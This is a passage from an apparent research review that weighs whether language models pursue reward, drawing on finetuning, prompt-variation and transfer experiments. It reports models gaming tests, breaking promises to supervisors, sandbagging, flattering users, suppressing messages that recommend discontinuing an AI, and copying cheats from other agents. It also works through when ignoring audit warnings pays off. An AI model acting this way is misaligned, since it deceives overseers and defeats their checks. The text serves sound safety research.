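A further experiment used a disagreement about honesty, which has higher stakes than the choice of quotation marks. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that required a restricted file-editing tool. To get the access rights it needed, each copy had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

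| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The last column follows from the formula above:

Early: ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76) = −0.405 + 1.153 ≈ 0.75

Late: ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) = 1.901 + 2.314 ≈ 4.2

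Believing that the grader wants completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one.

Before any finetuning, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time. Teaching it that the grader rewards completion therefore changed this rate little, while teaching it that the grader rewards honesty changed it a great deal, as one would expect if the model had already assumed that finishing the task earns a high score. The early checkpoint's results are harder to interpret, because finetuning on either set of documents lowered its rate well below the original. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general.

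In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled a document on how the leadership treats broken commitments and considered whether it was in the kind of evaluation where admitting failure is correct. It concluded that it wasn't, because the grader would run unit tests and an honest refusal would fail them. It then made the promise and used the tool.

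A second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early and a large one late. However, the documents described situations rather like the promise task, which would have made their lessons easy to apply there. The same beliefs might have less effect on a task unlike anything in the documents.

### Other explanations for the rise

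The late checkpoint may just have been better at recalling the documents. Among the answers with the longest reasoning on the ten morally loaded tasks, it mentioned preferences from the documents about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. When the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly and confused none, the gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But on each of those ten tasks, this filter removed about 99% or more of the early checkpoint's answers, and on several it left none, so the few that remained may not be typical.

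A related problem is that the models almost never mentioned what anyone except the grader wanted. In another transcript from Højmark and colleagues, the late checkpoint mentioned that the grader prefers single quotes but not that the leadership prefers double ones. This makes belief transfer possible again, because a model that has forgotten the disagreement could still treat the grader's preference as evidence of everyone else's. The promise task is less open to this objection because its prompt made clear what the supervisor wanted.

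The models knew the other preferences when asked directly, but each of the three validation models recalled its own authority's preference best. The researchers argue that this selective recall is itself a sign of what a model cares about. The leadership-pleasing model correctly stated the preference of European law 100% of the time after learning it alone, but only 27% of the time after learning it alongside a rival preference of the leadership. In some of the wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and gave the leadership's because it thought the leadership would want that. If the researchers are right, the gap reflects both how readily a model thinks of its grader and how willing it is to put the grader first, and can't separate the two.

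Other explanations fared less well. The rise remained when the researchers compared answers with reasoning of similar length, and when they used plain percentages instead of log-odds. The late checkpoint judged the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was about the same for every authority. Another explanation has not been tested: as a model gets better at programming, it may come to associate anything involving code with graders. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated with code.

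All the measurements come from finetuned copies, while the conclusions are about the original models. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by the same research team and the most detailed criticism of the method so far, concedes that the team never compared originals and copies on a broad range of unrelated prompts. Finetuning can also teach something the researchers didn't intend. When they tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too highly on a benchmark, the model sometimes concluded that this had already happened. It then did badly on purpose because it believed it wasn't capable of doing well.

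A model finetuned too little doesn't think of the documents during a task, while one finetuned too much starts writing its own documents in the middle of an evaluation. The team's impression is that on harder and longer tasks, models focus on the work and never consider the documents. A small gap on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't seeking reward. Most of the tasks in the study were short and fairly simple, so it provides little evidence about projects that take an agent hours or days.

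The method also depends on models not noticing that their beliefs are artificial. The researchers scanned about 80,000 answers for signs of suspicion and found one suggesting that the grader's supposed preference might be a red herring. The scan could only catch doubts stated in the answers, and more capable models may be more likely to detect the manipulation.

### Beliefs, cues and habits

The experiment resembles outcome devaluation in animals. Two copies of a model share the same training history up to the finetuning, learn something new away from the task, and then face the same prompts without feedback. A routine triggered only by features of the prompt would make both copies behave alike. If the finetuning changed nothing except beliefs, the 78-point gap means that such a routine can account for at most 22% of the late checkpoint's attempts at the promise task. For the early checkpoint,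 whose gap was 16 points, the limit is 84%. This higher limit doesn't show that the early checkpoint was following a routine, because it may have been worse at recalling the new belief. Similarly, a rat may keep pressing the lever because the devaluation failed.

The coding style results may reflect a more rigid routine than reward-seeking. Some of the documents contain code snippets in the preferred style, so finetuning may have tied that style to the kind of code that graders score. A task that resembled reinforcement learning could then trigger the style directly, without the model considering approval. If further training strengthened the model's association between coding tasks and graders, the gap would grow. This explanation fits the promise task less well, because the model there had to make a commitment and then act against it. It is still possible, though, since the documents described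 agents in similar dilemmas.

Even if the models were pursuing reward flexibly, they didn't need to plan far ahead. A model could produce the whole effect by remembering that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and acting on it. The Sokoban network had to work out a longer chain of consequences.

All of these tasks also look like they will be graded. A model that keeps its promises only because it believes the grader wants honesty may not keep them when it expects no grader. OpenAI makes a similar point about good behaviour that depends on a belief in monitoring. The grader gap can't predict what such a model would do instead.

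To check its memory, the researchers asked the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker in an ordinary chat which style users prefer. In 23 of 96 answers it stated no preference, usually because it tried to look the answer up in a code repository, on the web or in some other source that it didn't have. The researchers attribute this to a habit, picked up in training, of hunting for information about the grader. So a model whose coding style followed its beliefs about the grader very closely also seems to have had a search routine that it ran even where there was nothing to find.

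Pleasing the grader could itself be a fixed habit. The experiment changes what earns approval but never makes approval worthless, so it can't tell such a habit from a terminal or an instrumental wish for approval. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests changing whether the model believes the grader has any power over the model's long-term aims. Only an instrumental reward-seeker should respond to that change. The team thinks today's models are probably closer to the terminal kind, but all its results so far are consistent with both kinds.

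## Varying rewards, warnings and incentives in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues got unstable results when they told a model in the prompt what its grader wants. But prompts are much easier to change than weights, so researchers can keep a task fixed and test the same decision under many conditions, varying one fact about rewards or consequences at a time. If the model's behaviour changes to match, the model is not just repeating a routine triggered by the rest of the prompt.

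### Odd and even numbers

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a 2026 post about o3's training, describes a test in which the model answers with a single number. The prompt asks for an odd or an even number, but a stray block of metadata indicates that a grader rewards the opposite. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a late checkpoint is asked for a random odd number while the metadata indicates a reward for even ones. It reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. The post calls the share of answers that follow the metadata the "gaming rate" and compares it across an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the finished o3.

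The researchers built the environment because more realistic tests had given puzzling results. The model often recognised that a scenario was testing its behaviour, reasoned about this at length, and then misbehaved anyway. Its behaviour seemed to depend less on whether the scenario was real than on how someone would score it. The researchers therefore used a request for a number, which has no story that could be real or fake.

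To test whether the model followed the hint just because it was so conspicuous, the researchers renamed the reward field. Over the course of training, the model increasingly followed the hint when the field had a name like "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss". The model was therefore responding to the field's meaning and not just its presence. The result for "evaluation" is harder to explain. The researchers list it with the negative names, and the model didn't follow the hint under that name either, although a model that responded to any sign of a grader might have done so. The model may have learned to respond to a few particular words associated with reward.

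Rewording the instructions changed the gaming rate considerably, but the late checkpoint always followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the finished o3. It did so even when the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language of eight punctuation marks in which a single letter can take dozens of plus or minus signs. The late checkpoint worked out the program's output by reasoning alone and then followed the hint. A habit of reacting to the word "reward" could not have produced this, because the word did not appear until the model decoded it. The model was therefore flexible at least in how it found out what the grader wanted.

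### Warnings and bluffs

The late checkpoint was less responsive to warnings. The researchers told it that following the hint would be misaligned, then added increasingly emphatic statements that they did not want this behaviour. It still followed the hint some of the time. Next they added a notice that a certain percentage of responses must be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The model became somewhat more careful as the percentage rose, but sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. Finally, they told it that a person would review its reasoning whenever it violated the user's instructions, but it still sometimes followed the hint. The researchers claim only that the behaviour never stopped entirely, so the warnings may still have worked much of the time.

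One could read this persistence as a fixed pull towards anything labelled as reward. However, a flexible reward-seeker has no reason to care that the developers disapprove unless their disapproval affects its reward. A check is different, because it might. Suppose that following the hint earns 1, obeying the user earns 0, and an audit that catches the model costs it k. If the audit rate is a, and the model thinks the audit is genuine with probability d, following the hint earns on average

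1 − d × a × k

If the penalty only cancels the reward (k = 1), following the hint still earns 0.01 on average at an audit rate of 99%. If the penalty is 2 and the audit rate is 90%, a model that assigns the notice a 100% chance of being true should obey the user, because the expected reward for following the hint is −0.8. If it assigns a 50% chance, the expected reward rises to 0.1 and it should follow the hint. The notice didn't mention any penalty, so a high gaming rate under near-certain auditing is compatible with careful calculation.

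The late checkpoint's reasoning often contained doubts about the threat of review, including suggestions that the dataset was too big for anyone to check by hand and that the warning was only there to scare it. These doubts could be sincere inferences from a false premise, or an excuse for something the model was going to do anyway. Varying how believable the warning is, while keeping the stated penalty the same, would help to distinguish these explanations. If doubt drives the behaviour, the behaviour should become less common when the warning is more credible.

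Warnings have had limited effects in more complex tasks too. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, such as test data that nearly duplicates the training data. Judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. A prompt telling agents not to rely on strategies that would generalise poorly lowered the rate by only 6.21 percentage points on average, and it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate by 8.3 points. Rates varied far more by type of task, from 16.3% to 82.5%. Such a warning may fail because the agent doesn't realise that its shortcut is one of the forbidden strategies.

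That excuse is weaker when the prompt forbids hacking outright, as in one condition of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). Models playing Wordle and two other puzzles still sometimes hacked. The researchers also varied how strongly the prompt stressed the need to win. Claude and Gemini hacked less when the prompt stressed winning more, though one would expect the opposite from an agent that cheats in order to win. Perhaps the dramatic wording made them suspect a test, but the experiment does not establish this.

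### Does open cheating reveal the motive?

In the comments on the toy environment, one reader argued that only a model that wants reward in the current episode, or something close to it, would cheat so openly. A schemer should hold back, because it would expect developers to notice the cheating and train it away. On this view, the late checkpoint's open cheating reveals its motive, much as accepting reward for doing something harmful would.

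One of the researchers disagreed, and thought the correct conclusion about the checkpoint was "we can't tell what it is". Developers don't usually delay a release or heavily retrain a model because it cheated on a toy problem, so a schemer could reasonably decide that the risk was small. The checkpoint had also had no safety training, so it had little reason to think that looking misaligned would have bad consequences for it. And a model with long-term aims might cheat without thinking about them. If pursuing reward directly had worked well throughout training, the model could have learned to do so as a rule of thumb.

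The transcripts did not settle the question for either side. The researcher reported that the model's reasoning often wandered through several layers of what the developers might want it to think they wanted. The model sometimes concluded that it wouldn't get caught, and sometimes that the developers really intended it to follow the hint. The reader still thought cheating here would be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer.

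Their disagreement depends largely on what the model expects to happen if someone catches it, which the toy environment doesn't measure. The researcher did not think this model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. The researcher worried that developers might take openly reward-seeking behaviour in a toy problem as proof that a more capable model was not scheming.

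### Putting a price on honesty

A sliding scale of costs gives more information than a warning that a model can dismiss as a bluff. Gerson and Aditya had models play noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins, against an opponent strong enough to beat them. A win earned 10 points and a loss or draw cost 1. The models could cheat by tampering with the game, or could legitimately buy a hint that gave them the best move. The researchers changed only the price of a hint, and looked at

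hint share = attempts that used a hint ÷ (attempts that used a hint + attempts that cheated)

If an attempt included both, they counted whichever came first. As hints became more expensive, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro bought fewer and cheated more. At a price of 11, winning with one hint leaves −1 point, the same as losing, and all three almost never bought one. The same pattern appeared in chess. There were only 20 attempts at each price, but the trend was roughly linear for all three models in both games, which is hard to explain by a routine that ignored the price.

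Something other than points, perhaps a reluctance to cheat, must have discouraged these models from cheating. Cheating lost them no points, so a model that only maximised points would have cheated even when a hint took away just a few. When models could not buy hints, they cheated either almost always or almost never, which hid the trade-off between keeping points and avoiding cheating.

Three weaker OpenAI models, o3-mini, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, often bought hints even at a price of 11. They may have had a habit of accepting legitimate help, or they may have failed to work out that buying hints was no longer worthwhile. Yet in the finetuning experiments, gpt-oss-120b's coding style did change with its beliefs about graders.

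The experiment also shows that models can respond differently to a result they are told about than to one they experience. Each model played a practice game before the official game, and both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more after losing it than after winning it. When the researchers only told o3 how a practice game had gone, the result made no significant difference to its behaviour. GPT-5 responded to being told, but less strongly than to playing the game. A model that ignores a statement in the prompt might therefore respond to the same fact if it learned it from experience.

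### Twelve factors at once

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a much larger test of how circumstances affect misbehaviour. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions a model takes on its own that people would disapprove of. In one scenario, an AI assistant that sorts workplace messages can suppress a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued. In another, a spam filter can hide a security alert about an AI. They collected 628,653 attempts by 23 models in 11 scenarios, varying twelve factors independently.

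| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| A goal stated in the system prompt | Instructions to avoid misaligned actions |
| A conflict between the AI's goal and people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| A threat to replace or restrict the AI | Instructions on how to reason |
| Human review of the AI's actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the misbehaviour would achieve its purpose | The date of the scenario |
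| Whether people can see the AI's reasoning | The name of the tag around its reasoning |

The strategic factors are those that should matter to an agent that pursues a goal by weighing consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues describe deciding which factors count as strategic as a judgement call. None of the factors changes what a grader rewards, so the study tests whether models respond to consequences in general, not whether they seek reward.

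To estimate each factor's effect, they used a Bayesian generalised linear model, in this case a logistic regression:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b is a baseline for a given model and scenario, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the contribution of factor i. The Bayesian analysis starts from a broad range of possible values for b and the contributions, then uses the data to narrow it. Because the contributions add on the log-odds scale, a factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 5% to about 9.5%, and a rate of 50% to about 67%.

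They then compared how well four versions of the equation fitted the data, measured by the logarithm of the probability that each gave to the observed behaviour. Version A had only strategic factors, B only non-strategic factors, C all twelve, and D none. The share of the explained behaviour that they credit to strategic factors is

[(A − D) + (C − B)] / [2(C − D)]

This averages what the strategic factors add on their own and what they add once the other factors are included. For example, if the scores were A = −940, B = −950, C = −900 and D = −1,000, the strategic share would be (60 + 50)/200, or 55%.

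For the 17 models with enough data, strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the equation explained, with most models between 30% and 70%. This share had no clear trend as models became more capable. Stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid misalignment and instructions about independence had the largest effects. *SchemeArena* (2026) similarly finds that explicit goals are the strongest driver of scheming, while oversight has mixed effects.

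A goal stated in the system prompt counts as strategic, but a model may act on it because it is an instruction, so the strategic share of about half may include misbehaviour that didn't come from weighing consequences. The factor closest to a test of outcome-tracking is whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. In one scenario, an assistant can withhold an email, but the user will meet the recipient later that day anyway. Varying this factor resembles the contingency degradation experiments on animals, and it had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences drive the models less than the more prominent parts of the story do. They add that these changes were often subtle, whereas the documents spelled out goal conflicts and threats over several paragraphs, so models may not have noticed that their actions had become pointless.

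The way the scenarios were developed also adds uncertainty. The models typically didn't misbehave in early versions, so the researchers modified the scenarios until some did. If they had tested these changes only with a threat present, removing the threat would probably have reduced misbehaviour even if the models weren't responding to the threat itself, because the scenario had been tuned to that condition. They reduced this problem by testing their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors.

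Some of the behaviour may also have been harmless. Recent Claude models showed especially large effects of goal conflict, mainly in a scenario where a user asks the assistant to email a colleague about buying computer chips. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. Leaving out this scenario and three other ambiguous ones greatly reduced the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts in the more capable half of the models, and lowered the share of their behaviour that strategic factors explained.

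### Suspicion, instructions and outcomes

Changing an incentive can also change whether a model thinks it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in 30% of the transcripts they scanned from Claude Opus 4.5 and about 46% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. Goal conflicts, oversight and whether an action would work affected how often Claude 4.5 models voiced the suspicion. If adding a goal conflict changes behaviour, the model may be responding to the conflict itself or to the impression that someone has staged it. OpenAI saw a related effect when it reversed which test scores would block a model's deployment. Reasoning about evaluation increased over training only when high scores would block it.

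Models' suspicion that they are being tested also complicates the comparison between the late checkpoint and the finished o3, which followed the toy hint less often. The reader who thought the hint test revealed a motive suggested that o3's safety training had mostly removed the tendency for the right reasons. The researcher was confident that o3 often resisted the hint because it recognised an alignment test, as o3 wrote about this explicitly and at length. A change in the gaming rate can therefore come from a change in either what a model wants or what it recognises as a test.

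Models may also mistake a hint for an instruction. *Steering RL Training* calls this "instruction confusion" and avoids tests that suggest a wrong answer and then check whether the model uses it. In the toy environment, a model could take the metadata as a sign of what the developers really want. Explicitly telling the model that the developers don't want it to follow the hint makes this reading less plausible, but the late checkpoint could still rationalize it.

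The same ambiguity can affect coding tests. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses small Python tasks in which four tests agree with the written specification and one contradicts it. For example, one function should ignore punctuation when it checks for palindromes, but a test requires it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers tell the agent to follow the specification, but also that the task is accepted when all the tests pass. They count writing a special case for the faulty test as cheating, but the agent might believe that it is meeting the acceptance rule. They also record whether the agent mentions the conflict in its report. This helps distinguish cheating from misunderstanding, because an agent that has honestly misunderstood its instructions has little reason to hide the problem.

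Finally, a model can respond to text about reward without tracking what actually earns reward. In the toy environment no reward ever arrives, so a model that has learned to do whatever a field called "reward" indicates would behave just like one that pursues reward flexibly. In the hint-buying game, the prompt included an instruction to get the highest score possible, so weighing up points was part of following the user's instructions. A stronger test would let a model discover, over several attempts, that the stated reward is wrong. A model that tracks outcomes should then switch to the rule that earns reward, while a model that only follows the text should keep to the stated rule.

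## Whether learned exploits carry over to new tasks

Researchers can also keep the incentives the same and change the task. A learned routine should appear only when the features that trigger it are present, so an agent that has only learned to edit one kind of test file should do no harm on a task without such a file. An agent that pursues reward should look for any loophole in the new task, even one it has never used. Researchers therefore usually train a model on tasks with known loopholes, then test it on *held-out* tasks, which it didn't see in training and which have different loopholes.

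If a model that learned to cheat on one task doesn't cheat on a new one, it probably learned a narrow routine, as long as it was capable of finding the new loophole. If the cheating carries over, the result is harder to interpret. The routine may be broader than the researchers assumed. For example, "write whatever makes the visible check pass" applies to many tasks and requires no beliefs about what a grader rewards. The model may also have learned to act as a character that cheats, or it may be imitating text about AIs that cheat.

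### Cheating that nobody rewarded

Text about cheating can change a model's behaviour on several kinds of task. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment that trained models on documents about a fictional Claude driven to maximise reward. The documents discussed cheating but didn't demonstrate it. Without any reward for cheating, they raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% on tasks such as writing a review that had to make a phone look good. Documents about a Claude that never cheats lowered the rate to 3.5%. Another model was trained on the pro-cheating documents and then given further training that rewarded only the format of its answers. It flattered users about politics more often, and its attempts to tamper with Python tests rose from 0.02% to 0.09% of cases.

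Some evidence also points to a learned character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study from OpenAI, describes finetuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that modified, skipped or hard-coded unit tests. Its appendix reports that this reward hacking caused some misaligned behaviour on tests for deception, including lying about tools and sabotaging oversight. A wish for reward explains this poorly, because lying about a tool doesn't help a model pass a unit test. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found less consistent side effects of this kind when models learned to hack through reinforcement learning, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

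### From flattery to faulty code

Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) describe *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* as the first study of this kind of transfer. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on the set, the model could score by agreeing with a user's opinion, endorsing a user's factual mistake, telling people what they already believed about an event they had missed, or picking the answer that the prompt said would earn the most points. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers per question and the researchers finetuned it on the highest-scoring answer.

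The four held-out datasets allowed other kinds of cheating, such as choosing code that handles only the listed test cases, or acting as an email assistant and hiding a complaint about itself. Cheating on them became 2.6 times as common on average, but the increase ranged from 1 percentage point for the email assistant to 19 for choosing code. The model also reasoned more often about how someone would evaluate its answer. The researchers suggest that training on several hackable datasets strengthens whatever reasoning helps on all of them. *Physics of RL* later described this mechanism mathematically.

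Part of the 2.6-fold rise may be a general effect of training rather than of learned exploits, since the figure only compares the model with an earlier version of itself. In a separate experiment, the researchers finetuned the model on ready-made answers or put such answers in its prompt. Models that saw cheating answers cheated 1.3 to 2 times as often on held-out tasks as the better of two comparison models, one shown honest answers and the other shown none. But honest answers also increased cheating in most settings, perhaps because finetuning on almost anything can weaken a model's safeguards.

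*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic experiment that Turner cites as evidence against reward optimisation, also tested whether learned exploits transfer to new tasks. Claude trained only on lesser exploits, starting with flattery, before it had the chance to rewrite its reward function. It did so a few times, which suggests that something had carried over, but a model with a strong and general drive for reward would presumably have done so much more often.

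*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) came closer to testing whether a model uses its beliefs about the grader. The researchers trained a model on text about invented biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had only read about. Past reward couldn't have built a separate routine for each of those, so the model must have drawn on the text. It could have done this to score well with the reward model or just to act as the text described.

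*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes models finetuned on conversations in which an assistant games its score in harmless ways. In one, the assistant is asked for a thank-you note and told that the score depends on how many grateful phrases it contains. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt, 2026), these models also cheated on unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic tasks and ones with more serious exploits, and some became misaligned in other ways. The models imitated finished examples rather than discovering exploits themselves, so a learned character explains the result at least as well as pursuit of reward does.

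Transfer can run in both directions between very different exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A single narrow routine seems unlikely to cover both flattering a user and gaming a test. However, a model that had become less scrupulous in general would show the same pattern without any reasoning about graders.

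### When the method of cheating changes

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) looked at whether a model carries over a particular trick or a general tendency to cheat. In their training task, the model has to combine numbers to reach a target. It earns reward if a test file reports success, but it can edit that file. The researchers first finetuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then used reinforcement learning. After this training, one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96% of problems, always by disabling the check. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the finetuning data, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no cheating.

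Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where cheating meant writing code that fitted only the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share of cheating solutions rose from 3% to 38% for the same model, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a specific technique.

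The rise in this share from 4% to 41% probably reflects a greater tendency to cheat. The share could also rise if a model became worse at honest programming, since fewer honest solutions would pass. But if the number of cheating solutions had stayed the same, honest passes would have had to fall to about a seventeenth of their original number to produce this rise. The tendency to cheat needn't involve any thought about reward, because disabling a check and fitting the visible tests are both ways of making a test pass.

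A model may also fail to use a new exploit because it can't find it. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, measures ability and inclination separately. The group finetuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b each found about 35%. Without this request, gpt-oss-20b still used about 25%, but Qwen used less than 5%. The same training can evidently give one model a broad tendency to cheat, while another is able to cheat in new ways but has little inclination to do so unless asked.

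Whether exploits carry over also depends on how similar the new tasks are to the training tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning on coding tasks it could hack. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on held-out coding puzzles whose tests contradicted the instructions. The rate rose only slightly on larger software problems and on the text prompts from *School of Reward Hacks*, although the model already cheated often on the text prompts, which left less room for an increase.

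Before the same reinforcement learning, they also trained versions of the model on a constitution that forbade gaming evaluations. These versions still learned to cheat on code, but on the text prompts they cheated only about half as often as the model without a constitution. Mixing in conversations that rewarded the model for following its constitution did not reduce cheating on code. Both honesty and cheating stayed fairly close to the situations where the model had learned them, as one would expect of context-dependent habits.

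### A toolkit or a drive

Khursheed and colleagues took their coding tasks from Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt, who had trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a more varied collection. That collection required more than a handful of different exploits, many of which worked only if the model attended to the specific problem. The researchers hoped this variety would stop the models from memorising a few tricks. After training, both models attempted exploits on held-out tasks much more often than they had before.

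In one held-out task, a model could speed up a calculation by acquiring more processors than it was supposed to have. One trained model instead did the work before the timer started, an exploit the researchers had not expected. It may have been reusing a familiar trick rather than searching for a new loophole, since the researchers also list doing work before a timer starts among the exploits the models used in training.

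The models were much less resourceful elsewhere. In a maze task, a model could have found the file that computed its reward and seen how to game it. It rarely looked, though it succeeded when it did. The models generally tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop. Yudelson and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a set of strategies and a slight drive to use them. They argue that a general drive for reward would have produced fairly even gains wherever the reward could be gamed.

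That argument assumes that a model that wants reward is also good at looking for it. In a number-guessing task, the models rarely explored enough to find the most rewarded action but took it once they found it, which looks more like poor search than indifference. The researchers mention limited ability and a slight length penalty in training as possible causes. In belief tests by Højmark and colleagues, probably on the same two models, training had also made the models' coding style depend more on what they thought graders liked. A learned set of exploits can't explain that change, although it may explain which loopholes the models found. Making the loophole obvious would help to distinguish a weak drive for reward from poor search.

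Training can also force a model to keep changing its exploit. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that institutions later closed. Whenever the model found a loophole, the simulation added a rule against it, and any later plan that broke this rule earned no reward. In those 32 systems, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes when trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 43% when it saw the growing list of new rules but its weights stayed fixed.

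No single exploit could keep earning reward here. However, much of the flexibility may be due to the training process, because the algorithm kept rewarding successful new plans and adjusting the weights after each rule change. The prompt also contained the scoring criteria, so the model didn't have to work out what earned reward.

### Catching an exploit from another agent

Agents can also pick up exploits from other agents without any change to their own weights. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to cheat, then showed code from those models to 14 other models working on different problems. After seeing ten examples from one cheating model, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 84.9% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%.

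The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was only 18.6% after ten examples from another cheating model that used a different exploit. Both exploits made the tests pass, so the reward doesn't explain the difference. The researchers point out that the exploit models picked up more often resembled reusable testing code, while the other looked unrelated to the task. This suggests that models were partly imitating code that seemed legitimate.

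*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming task in which one visible test demanded a wrong answer. The instructions forbade it to write special cases for the tests and allowed it to stop and explain the problem instead. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted and all other code as rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

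Some agents cheated even when they had nobody to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents with an empty team record who were not told this, only 4 of 68 cheated. Both groups had the same weights, so information about what the system accepts changed the agents' behaviour directly. This is better evidence of flexible reward pursuit than the copying is, although the agents may have taken the statement as permission to cheat.

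Vaid then tested whether agents kept cheating once the example was gone. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a second problem with an empty record, and 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing in the record was labelled as accepted, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

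The carry-over therefore depended mainly on what remained in the agent's context. Similarly, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that models with memory that persists between games tend to keep hacking once they have started. Vaid's second problem had the same kind of flaw as the first, so an agent could solve it by reusing the method it had just seen. This means the experiment doesn't show that agents looked for new loopholes.

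### Why rejected cheats still spread

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it in two of Vaid's experiments, so acceptance is probably not the only reason agents copy cheats. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In the other, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate.

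The agents did respond to these labels, and more strongly than the percentages suggest. When the rate of cheating fell from 96% to 68%, the odds of cheating fell by a factor of 11, from 24 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Vaid estimates that the odds of copying a cheat were 22 times as high when it was labelled as accepted as when it was labelled as rejected or reversed, or had no label.

Copying a rejected cheat can be sensible for an agent that pursues only acceptance. Under the test-based rule, correct code also gets rejected, because it fails the faulty test. If an agent estimates that a cheat has a probability *a* of acceptance and correct code has a probability *h*, and acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, it should cheat whenever *a* is greater than *h*. Seeing a rejection might lower *a* from 0.9 to 0.2, but if *h* is close to zero, cheating is still the better choice. The agents could also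 run the visible tests and see their cheats pass. Persistence here therefore isn't good evidence of a habit, just as it isn't in the experiments that only weaken the connection between responding and reward.

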